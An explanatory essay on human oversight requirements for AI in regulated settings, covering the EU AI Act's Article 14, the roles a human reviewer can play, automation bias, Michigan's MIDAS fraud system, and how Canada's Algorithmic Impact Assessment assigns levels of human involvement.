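# Human oversight roles in regulated AI: matching them to the setting and resolving conflicts among them

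## What a requirement for human oversight asks for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system, judge its outputs and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers turn to it when a system helps to decide something that matters a great deal to someone, such as a diagnosis or a welfare payment. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's version current to July 2026, obliges developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Legislators usually say much less about what the overseer should achieve.

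A hypothetical benefits agency buys an AI system that flags some incoming claims as fraudulent. A caseworker reviews each flag, and the agency stops a payment only if the caseworker confirms the flag. The agency can truthfully tell a regulator that a human makes every decision, but that doesn't establish what the caseworker's role is meant to achieve.

The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch mistakes. Some flagged claimants are honest, and to find them the caseworker needs time with each file, evidence that the AI did not supply, and permission to disagree with it. If the legislators mainly wanted claimants to get reasons, the caseworker has to know why the system raised the flag and explain it in a letter that the claimant can contest. Someone who corrects flags very well but by instinct would fail at this. If the legislators thought that nobody should lose an income without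 a person having listened to them, the caseworker has to speak to claimants by telephone, which leaves less time for the rest of the queue. A caseworker who is there to stop the system when it breaks needs figures across thousands of claims, because a fault that doubles the flags from one district can't be seen in a single file. If the purpose is to have somebody to blame, the caseworker's signature is enough, whether or not they are good at the work.

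Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, made the human's purpose central to the subject in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). The paper lists nine roles that a human might fill, some of which have nothing to do with accuracy. They cite a survey by Ben Green that found more than forty government policies requiring human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and they complain that such rules typically omit the reason for involving a human. Without a stated reason, nobody can tell whether the human improves the system or whether the rule has worked. The three say they disagree about how far to trust machines with decisions at all, so their argument does not depend on a particular view of that question.

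The aim of human oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For the benefits agency, this aim does very little to narrow down the caseworker's role, because a wrong flag, an unexplained refusal and a system-wide fault all threaten a claimant's rights but call for different work.

### The people involved and where they stand

The company that developed the fraud system and put it on the market is its provider. The agency, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. The caseworker is the reviewer, meaning the person who checks or approves the outputs, whatever title a law gives them.

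Article 14 divides oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider builds some measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. It must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. In the fraud case, the provider and the agency control most of what determines whether the caseworker can do the job. The provider might build a screen that shows which entries triggered a flag, while the agency sets the caseload and trains the staff.

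*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how the Polish employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers at job centres had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

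People describe the reviewer's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it:

- A human **in the loop** is a person whose approval or decision each AI output needs before it takes effect. The caseworker is in the loop.
- A human **on the loop** monitors a running system and can intervene, without approving each decision. If flags stopped payments automatically while the caseworker watched a dashboard and could reverse them, the caseworker would be on the loop.
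- A human **over the loop** is a person or body that sets a system's limits and reviews its overall results. An agency committee that bars the system from certain kinds of claim and reads the quarterly error figures is over the loop.

Usage is looser than this. Crootof and her co-authors count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including people who are useless there and many whom others would place "on" it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training. Two officials can therefore agree on "a human in the loop" but have different roles in mind, such as a pilot and a data labeller.

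People also tend to confuse accountability with liability. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, while liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. They can fall on different parties. After a wrongly stopped payment, for example, the caseworker might have to explain the decision to a tribunal while the agency pays the compensation. A law that requires an explanation does not by itself settle who pays, and a claimant can win compensation without learning what went wrong.

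### A necessary link or an outside check

Researchers were still arguing over basic definitions in 2026. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous", and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that notions of human oversight "lack a common foundational understanding". The two complaints are not fully independent, because Baum and Laux are also among the second paper's twenty authors.

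Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether a decision would still be made without the human. If it would not, the human's involvement is *constitutive* because the decision depends on it, and they compare the person to a gate. If the decision would still be made, but the human could have prevented or changed it, the involvement is *corrective*, and the person is more like a switch. For example, a caseworker's involvement is constitutive if the agency needs her confirmation before it stops a payment. If the agency changes the software so that payments stop at midnight unless she cancels the stop, her involvement becomes corrective, even though she is still at the same desk.

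Baum and Laux regard the difference between these two arrangements as one of kind, although an influential scale of automation levels puts them next to each other, at levels five and six, as if the second merely gave the machine a little more authority. If the caseworker is ill, flagged claimants keep receiving money under the gate because their flags wait for review, but under the switch they all lose it.

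The label depends on which decision one considers, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. Suppose a flagged claim goes unpaid until the caseworker clears it. The caseworker is then a gate for the payment and a switch for the suspension, so a rule that "a human must approve" could either protect claimants or hold up their money. Anyone drafting such a rule would do well to state what happens if the human does nothing.

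Timing matters in a similar way. A reviewer who reads Monday's flags on Friday can still protect the flagged claimants if the agency holds its decisions until then. If the payments stopped on Monday, the review is too late to prevent that, though it may improve the following week's flags. Baum and Laux also count setting the bounds within which a system may act as corrective work done in advance. They classify this as "on the loop", although it is much of what a body over the loop does.

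Baum and Laux's more contentious claim is that human oversight, properly speaking, is always corrective. The overseer stands outside the decision process, prepared and able to intervene. On this view, a caseworker who must click "approve" on every flag and does so without thinking is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. Baum and Laux use this distinction to contrast two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and they argue that a perfunctory approval step could satisfy its wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so a well-prepared person on the loop might protect claimants better than a bored person in the loop. Kaminski, however, has argued that Article 22 already requires *meaningful* human involvement.

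In practice one person often does both jobs. Baum and Laux allow for this but warn that someone who must keep a process moving is part of it and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They propose adding a second, independent check elsewhere in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues build the same idea into a framework with a *task layer*, where people and the AI do the work, and an *oversight layer*, where others monitor that work. They divide oversight into checks on single outputs as they occur, reviews of the system's aggregate behaviour, and enforcement of legal and contractual duties.

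The distinction between the task layer and the oversight layer is hard to apply consistently. In the paper's worked example, radiologists who review an AI's flags on head scans belong to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits them belongs to the oversight layer. Elsewhere in the paper, a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report for one patient counts as real-time oversight. The benefits caseworker could belong to either layer. The distinction does show, however, that a caseworker's involvement in a task doesn't guarantee that anyone is overseeing it.

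### Why adding a person makes a new system

The case for pairing people with machines rests on an old and reasonable intuition that each is good at things the other does badly. The classic version appears in a 1951 report on the design of American air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report contained eleven short statements comparing people with the machines of the day.

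| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
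| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed this way of dividing work MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It looks like common sense at the benefits agency, where the AI sifts thousands of claims and the caseworker uses judgement on the unusual ones.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, objects that the list is "now well out of date". In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put its statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents rated machines above people at detection, perception and long-term memory, which Fitts had given to people. The survey measured opinion and did not test the abilities themselves. But machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, which Fitts had also given to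 people, so improvisation and judgement are the human entries that have lasted best. Those are roughly what the agency hopes its caseworker will supply.

A more damaging objection would hold even if every line of the list were still true. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) argues that automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines to it. The paper proposes asking how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what. Before the agency bought its system, the caseworker might have read claims of every kind and known what an ordinary one looked like. Now the caseworker sees only claims the system has flagged as suspicious, and no longer does the work that developed the judgement the agency was counting on.

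The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this monitoring task "impossible". Her argument is strongest when the operator must check the machine in real time and has no better information. A caseworker who can phone a claimant or ask for a payslip is better placed to check the system, if the caseload leaves time.

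Fitts and his co-authors anticipated some of this. In their 1951 report, they urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down, and in 1962 Fitts called the effort of making the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Some researchers still defend the list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) argue in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people hand a task to a machine once the machine does it better. They add that the list's critics talk about teamwork but give engineers no explicit answer about what to automate. That is a fair point, but they are defending the list as a theory of how people divide work, and a legislator who wants the caseworker to succeed needs a method for designing the arrangement.

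Crootof and colleagues call the legislator's version of the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that adding a human to a machine yields the best of both and creates no new problems. Instead, the human can slow the machine down while the machine's pace impairs the human's judgement. Some failures arise only when the two are combined. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain, wary of an error-prone navigation system, had switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman took it in.

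The new system also includes the organisation around the reviewer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

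Even without such targets, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experiments have measured it in radiologists, among others. The philosophical article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily at hand, as when a caseworker never opens the attached payslip. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when a caseworker reads the payslip, sees that it clears the claimant and still confirms the flag. More time per file might help the first caseworker but would do little for the second, who may be afraid of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

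Article 14 requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. The EDPS would go further. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the system is operating on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly. It is hard to tell from the benefits agency's records whether its staff rely on the system that heavily, because a caseworker who confirms 98% of flags may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading the files.

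## Deciding what the human is there to do

A caseworker who confirms 98% of flags may still be doing the job properly if the job is to explain decisions or slow them down. Crootof and colleagues' list of nine roles is illustrative and includes purposes they find distasteful as well as ones they admire. They divide the first role, correction, into three kinds.

| Role | Example | What the person must have |
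|---|---|---|
| Corrective: errors | An investigator clears a claimant whom the software wrongly accused of fraud. | Power to change the result, evidence from outside the system, time and expertise |
| Corrective: situation | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusion, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. | Power to change the result, knowledge of the individual and expertise |
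| Corrective: bias | An officer checks face-recognition matches because the software misidentifies Black women more often than white men. | Power to change the result, and error figures for each group |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive. | Power to stop or replace the system, early warning and practised skill |
| Justificatory | An official tells a prisoner why the state refused parole. | Insight into how the system reached its result |
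| Dignitary | A judge hears a defendant before passing a sentence that an algorithm recommended. | Presence on one view; on another, time to listen and power to respond |
| Accountability | A doctor answers for a treatment chosen after reading the software's advice. | Power, information, judgement and time if the blame is to be fair; otherwise only presence |
| Stand-in | An agency points to an official's signature as proof that it has done something about the risks of automation. | Presence |
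| Friction | A trader must approve each order by hand, which slows high-frequency trading. | A required step that takes time |
| Warm body | A rule keeps a driver in an automated truck so that the driver keeps the job. | Presence |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialist software and puts the result into plain words. | Familiarity with the software and the client |

Crootof and colleagues spell out what correcting errors, giving reasons and absorbing blame require. The other entries in the last column follow from these researchers' descriptions of each role.

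Their contrast between correcting and explaining is the most useful for anyone drafting a requirement. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome, while someone who explains the machine's decision needs insight into it but doesn't need that power. The benefits agency could therefore leave the explaining to someone with no authority over payments.

This separation only works if somebody else can act on the explanation. Claimants want reasons partly so that they can contest a decision, and an objection sent to a person who can't change anything has no effect. Crootof and colleagues take an example from Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, in which a clerk at a motor vehicle office can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do". An explainer who doesn't know how the system reached its result can also mislead, because her reasons are a rationalisation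 after the fact, even if the claimant finds them convincing.

One person can fill several of these roles, and the demands then add up. A caseworker who must correct flags and explain them needs authority, outside evidence, insight into the system, and enough time to use all three. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file and approves everything corrects no errors but still provides friction.

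### What happened in Michigan

Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to find and penalise fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. They report that a later audit found 93% of its fully automated fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% of those with a human reviewer. Both figures have a basis in official reviews, but they come from different counts, and neither is quite an error rate.

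The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in its December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The software compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the quarter's pay evenly over thirteen weeks. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would therefore appear to have earned wages while claiming.

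MIDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes to an old address or an online account. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or fourteen for people who used the post, the system recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Claimants who did answer had to choose from a list of reasons for believing they were entitled to the money. The system also recorded a finding of fraud for anyone who chose "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent, which the program could not assess.

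The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment and collected them from tax refunds and wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

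The 93% figure dates from late 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered a re-examination of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts. The state, working with the US Department of Labor, re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, so the "audit" was largely the state checking its own work. Michigan's Auditor General audited the system separately, but the findings that the court describes concern poor evidence, unclear notices and undelivered mail.

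The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency continued its review and reported again in May 2017, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. That count covered 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed.

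| Count | Who decided originally | Cases re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The fairest comparison is therefore 85% against 44%. In May, the Associated Press (2017) had already reported 93% alongside 44%, and Crootof and colleagues took their two figures from a later AP report.

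A gap of 41 percentage points is still large, and it is some evidence that human review helped, but it doesn't measure how much. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The examiners also overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, which probably affected the computer's cases most, because silence led so readily to an automatic finding. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The fraud findings were still serious errors for people facing a fourfold penalty, because the penalty depended on intent.

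A legislator would most like to know the investigators' detection rate, the share of wrong flags that they corrected, but no one can calculate it from these figures. The state re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty, so its count left out any flag that an investigator threw out. Suppose the investigators received 1,000 flags, of which 850 were wrong, and threw out none of the correct ones. If 44% of the resulting penalties were wrong, they must have caught about 732 of the 850 wrong flags, a detection rate of 86%. But if only 440 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, they could have confirmed every flag and produced the same 44%.

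The May release shows why so many wrong findings got past the staff. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. According to the court record, staff could decide cases with the same decision trees as the software. Even a conscientious investigator who applies the software's formula to the same data will repeat its mistake. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. People are well placed to make that kind of correction, but they need to be given time to call claimants.

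One of Michigan's contractors recommended automation as a way to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh. Some of this reluctance may have been laxity. Carr notes that the state's auditor had earlier found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. But the reluctance was also the nearest thing the agency had to a check on whether claimants had intended to deceive, and the contractor treated it as a fault to eliminate.

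It was unclear which cases a human had decided. The agency estimated that what the claimants' lawyers called "auto-adjudication" accounted for about 14.8% of the fraud findings, but in the final count, 64% of the unappealed penalties were attributed to the computer. In one case, an employee typed in the man's old handwritten answers and opened the file, and about four hours later the system closed it with a finding of fraud. Another employee later swore that she had adjudicated the claims herself. The lawyers first alleged that humans hardly ever reviewed anything, but eventually called the oversight "cursory at best".

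Since August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had required trained staff to review every potential fraud case, and it made that commitment part of a legal settlement, announced in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Crootof and colleagues present this as a state putting humans in the loop to catch errors. The settlement also addressed the errors more directly by committing the agency to obtain wage records that let it assign pay to a particular week, and to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants. Weekly wage records remove the most common fault in the May count whether or not anyone reviews the file.

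### Purposes in disguise

When everyone agrees that the problem is wrong findings, better wage data is an obvious remedy. The remedy is much harder to see when people argue about errors but want the human there for another reason. Crootof and colleagues call such stated reasons "faux goals", and their main example is job protection presented as error correction. Many professionals have a stake in keeping their work, and they can easily argue that a machine needs them to catch its mistakes. The American Medical Association, for instance, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which stresses that AI should assist doctors. That preference is reasonable on medical grounds, but it also serves doctors' interest in keeping their work.

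A law might require every automated truck to carry an alert driver. The driver may be there to take over in an emergency, to keep a job that a union has fought for, or to take the blame after a crash. If the aim is safety, the legislature could instead require the trucks to meet a stricter safety standard. That might save more lives, and it would avoid the accidents that a bored driver causes by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, but it might also put the driver out of work. If the union has defended the driver's job only on safety grounds, it can't easily raise this objection, and the legislature won't think to discuss retraining or a slower introduction of the trucks.

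The job-protection argument is respectable when people make it openly. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, holds that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the way communities govern themselves, and that wages keep the economy going. A legislature could accept all of this and still ask what harm protecting jobs would do. Crootof and colleagues remark that protecting doctors' jobs may be a fine thing, "but not if the protected doctors injure more patients".

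One way to check whether a rule's stated purpose hides another is to ask its supporters whether they would still want the human if the machine made fewer mistakes alone. People who care only about mistakes should say no. A yes doesn't prove bad faith, because they may have a second purpose they would openly admit, or may distrust how the mistakes were measured. But it does mean the rule needs a justification other than reducing mistakes.

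People also disguise purposes other than job protection. A company might describe a driver as a safety measure when the driver's actual role is to be a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame and so shields the system and its makers. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a legal incentive for such empty claims. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say only that they had a "human in the loop". The paper, whose title is modelled on "greenwashing", objects that companies can use the phrase to reassure people without explaining what the human does or whether it has any effect.

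Even when the purpose of human review is sincere, something other than a reviewer can serve it better. Crootof and colleagues suggest performance standards and audits for errors, disclosure of reasons directly to the people affected, and a right to contest decisions where dignity is at stake. They also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but that it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had compiled it. An agency that wants claimants to accept its decisions might do better to stop buying data about them than to add a reviewer.

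### Whether a law should state the purpose

Legislators have a respectable reason for leaving the purpose out. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that legal systems often settle disputes by getting people to agree on a result when they can't agree on the principle behind it. Imagine a bill requiring a caseworker to review every fraud flag. Some members want fewer honest claimants to lose their money, others believe claimants deserve a hearing from a person, and a third group worries about caseworkers' jobs. They can all vote for the requirement, but if the bill had to state its purpose, it might fail and leave claimants with no reviewer.

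Vague wording has other advantages. A general law will apply to systems its drafters have never seen, and a hospital and a welfare office may need humans in different roles. Naming a single purpose can also do harm. If a law defines the caseworker's purpose as improving accuracy, a short-staffed manager may conclude that phoning claimants is a waste of time.

These are good arguments for leaving principles unstated, but they give weaker support to a bare requirement of "human involvement". In Sunstein's account, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. The members in the example could likewise agree, without ever discussing why, that the caseworker must be able to cancel a stop, must speak to the claimant and must have half an hour for each file. A law that says only that a human must take part does the opposite, because it settles on a phrase and leaves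 the particulars open. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, treats this as a separate kind of agreement, an "incompletely specified" one. It can give a law stability and flexibility, but it can also conceal large disagreements about particular cases.

If the legislature doesn't settle those disagreements, such as whether a caseworker should spend the afternoon on the telephone or clearing the queue, the manager who sets the targets will, and that manager is responsible for the budget. In Michigan, a contractor who thought staff were too lenient made part of that decision.

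Vagueness about the human's purpose also makes a law hard to evaluate. Crootof and colleagues had to infer that human oversight in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act was meant both to correct errors and to respect dignity, and they doubted that anyone could verify whether it met such broad goals. An inspector can count corrected errors or read letters to claimants, but needs to know which purpose to check.

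If legislators still can't agree on a role, Crootof and colleagues propose making the organisations that design or use a system state what they expect the human to do. A well-defended statement could earn lighter scrutiny, while a refusal or a false statement could bring a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court. The weakness, as they suspect, is that no organisation will admit the human is there to take the blame. Most would presumably claim that their reviewers correct errors. But that claim is one of the easier ones to check, because a reviewer who can't change the result, or who has only the machine's own data to go on, can't correct much.

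## Sorting deployments by the human role they need

An organisation defining its reviewers' role must start from the setting they will work in. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends tailoring oversight to the context and the level of risk, with "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" processes where people's rights are at high risk. But stricter oversight isn't always suitable. A compulsory approval step would protect the benefits agency's claimants, but it would delay a car's emergency brake so much that the brake would be useless.

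At least seven features of a setting bear on the choice.

| Feature | What it favours | What it rules out or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and size of harm | For grave harm to one person, a reviewer who corrects errors or hears that person; for small harms to many, a body over the loop | For harms spread thinly, reliance on single files, which won't show the pattern |
| Reversibility | For lasting harm, approval before the output takes effect | Review after the event as the only safeguard |
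| Speed | For decisions in seconds, limits set in advance and a person able to stop the system | Approval of each output |
| Volume | For large caseloads, audits of samples, with full review of the gravest cases | Careful correction of every output by a small staff |
| How well anyone can know the correct answer | Where evidence can settle it, correcting errors | Where it can't, a promise that the reviewer improves accuracy |
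| The reviewer's expertise and authority | With both, correcting errors and answering for the result | Without authority, correction and fair blame; without expertise, correction and sound reasons |
| Existing law | Whatever role the law already prescribes, such as giving reasons or holding a hearing | Automation of a judgement that the law reserves for a person |

A late correction helps only if the harm can be reversed. An agency can repay a stopped benefit, but the repayment won't return a home to someone who lost it in the meantime. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still step in before an output takes effect. Holding an output for approval helps only if waiting is safer than acting. A flagged claimant keeps receiving money while the flag is reviewed, but a patient may die if a heart monitor needs a nurse's approval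 before it sounds. Approving each output is also impractical for AI agents that act many times a minute.

The limits that volume places on human review can mostly be calculated. Canada's employment insurance programme generates about 300,000 recalculations of benefits a year, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, roughly a year's work for thirty people. A team of five would have less than two minutes for each. The five could still audit a sample or study the cases where the most money is at stake, but their manager couldn't honestly claim that they correct the system's errors across all cases.

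Deployments also differ in how well anyone can know the correct answer, which is easier to overlook. Weekly wage records can show whether a claimant worked in January, but no record can show whether a prisoner who was kept inside would have reoffended if released. Nobody can therefore find out whether an official who overruled the software and refused parole was right. The official can still listen to the prisoner and give reasons, so those are better purposes for a legislature to name for the role.

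*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests assessing the reviewer's position by authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A newly hired caseworker may have full authority to clear a claimant but not know what an honest but untidy claim looks like. An experienced caseworker may see at once that the claim is honest but need a manager's signature to clear the claimant.

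Existing law may determine the human role before anyone considers the other six features. In Michigan, fraud legally required intent, so a fully automatic fraud finding was indefensible however many cases there were. European data-protection law also gives people some rights to human involvement.

The features of a deployment often favour different human roles. Fraud flags are numerous, which favours checking a sample, but a wrong flag can do lasting damage, which favours having a person approve each one. One solution is to split the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the immigration department does this with some visitor visas. A system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications, then an officer assesses whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. A benefits agency could similarly let software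 clear claims without review and require a caseworker only before a payment stops. Mistakes in clearing claims would then cost the agency money but would not stop anyone's payments.

The agency can change some of these features, which may be easier than finding a role to suit the setting. It could keep payments going for fourteen days after a flag, which would slow the decision and make the harm easier to prevent. It could also give the caseworker authority she lacks.

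### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government converts features like these into a number. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as an activity the directive covers. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so having a caseworker wouldn't exempt the benefits agency.

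The directive also covers simple software. A program that averages wages and infers fraud replaces human judgement, so the directive would cover a Canadian federal version of Michigan's system even if it contained no machine learning. The directive does not cover software that only calculates or applies clear criteria already set out in law. It also does not apply to a few institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

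A department works out its obligations by filling in a questionnaire, which it must do at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of May 2026:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), its impact (52) and the data (55).
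2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, which means 62 points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level.

The level then determines what people must do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II and required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The government's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the same division between levels and described the human's work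 in more detail. The last two columns below follow that draft.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system can decide alone; people take part in quality assurance and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | As at Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision, and people review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness | Deputy head of the department |
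| IV: very high | 76–100% | As at Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The four levels therefore produce only two arrangements for the person handling a case. People are on or over the loop at the lower levels, and a reviewer is in the loop at the higher ones. That reviewer corrects errors, and the word "appropriateness" presumably means they also adjust for circumstances the system ignored. The extra caution at Level IV comes from ministers, who decide whether the system should run at all.

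The draft sets a different threshold for giving reasons. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit must receive an explanation of the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. A claimant at Level II might therefore be entitled to an explanation even if no human made the decision.

### Scoring the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department. Its staff might give the fraud system 14 points for the project, because the claimants are vulnerable and the stakes are high; 9 for the system; 10 for the algorithm, because it is hard to explain; 1 for the type of decision; 31 for impact; and 31 for data. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The total is 96 points, or 57% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, so the caseworker has to make the final decision.

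If the agency has documented enough safeguards to earn 62 points, the deduction brings 96 down to 81.6, or 48%. Assuming the level follows the reduced score, as the scoring rules imply, the system is now at Level II and may stop payments by itself. Some safeguard points can come from the human role. In the employment insurance assessment, which used an older version of the questionnaire, the department earned two points because officers could override the system and one because it logged the overrides. An agency can therefore earn points for letting people intervene and use them to drop the requirement that a person decide.

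Slightly optimistic scoring has the same effect. If the staff give the fraud system 19 points for impact instead of 31, the total is 84 and the system again falls, without any deduction, into Level II.

The employment insurance assessment shows how much a score depends on who answers the questions. The department wanted a machine-learning model to sort a backlog of recalculations into those that would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the last group. The model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information from several sources. The seven questions about how serious, lasting and reversible the consequences would be added one point each.

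The department gives little support for those low answers. To explain why the effects would be brief and reversible and would hardly touch anyone's rights, it pasted in the same paragraph each time, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical work. That paragraph describes the model's benefits when it works, not what happens when it fails. Only in its answer on economic interests does the department address failure. It reports that the model identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%" and that, at worst, someone owed a higher benefit doesn't get it. The 90% could mean that nine in ten of the closed claims deserved closing, or that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that deserve it. Only the first would show what share of the closures were wrong.

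Level I may still have been the right level. Officers randomly spot-checked claims with no expected change and recalculated any claim that a client asked about, which is a sensible use of staff for a large backlog of mostly trivial adjustments. But the assessment included no questions about how many files an officer would handle or how long each check would take, so the score could not reflect whether the spot checks were thorough.

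### Europe's single duty

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, but only to decide which rules apply to them. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels, from minimal risk to practices that the Act bans. High-risk systems include some that control access to essential public services, and the benefits agency's system would almost certainly count. All high-risk systems fall under Article 14, which requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but gives no scale for working out what that means in a given office.

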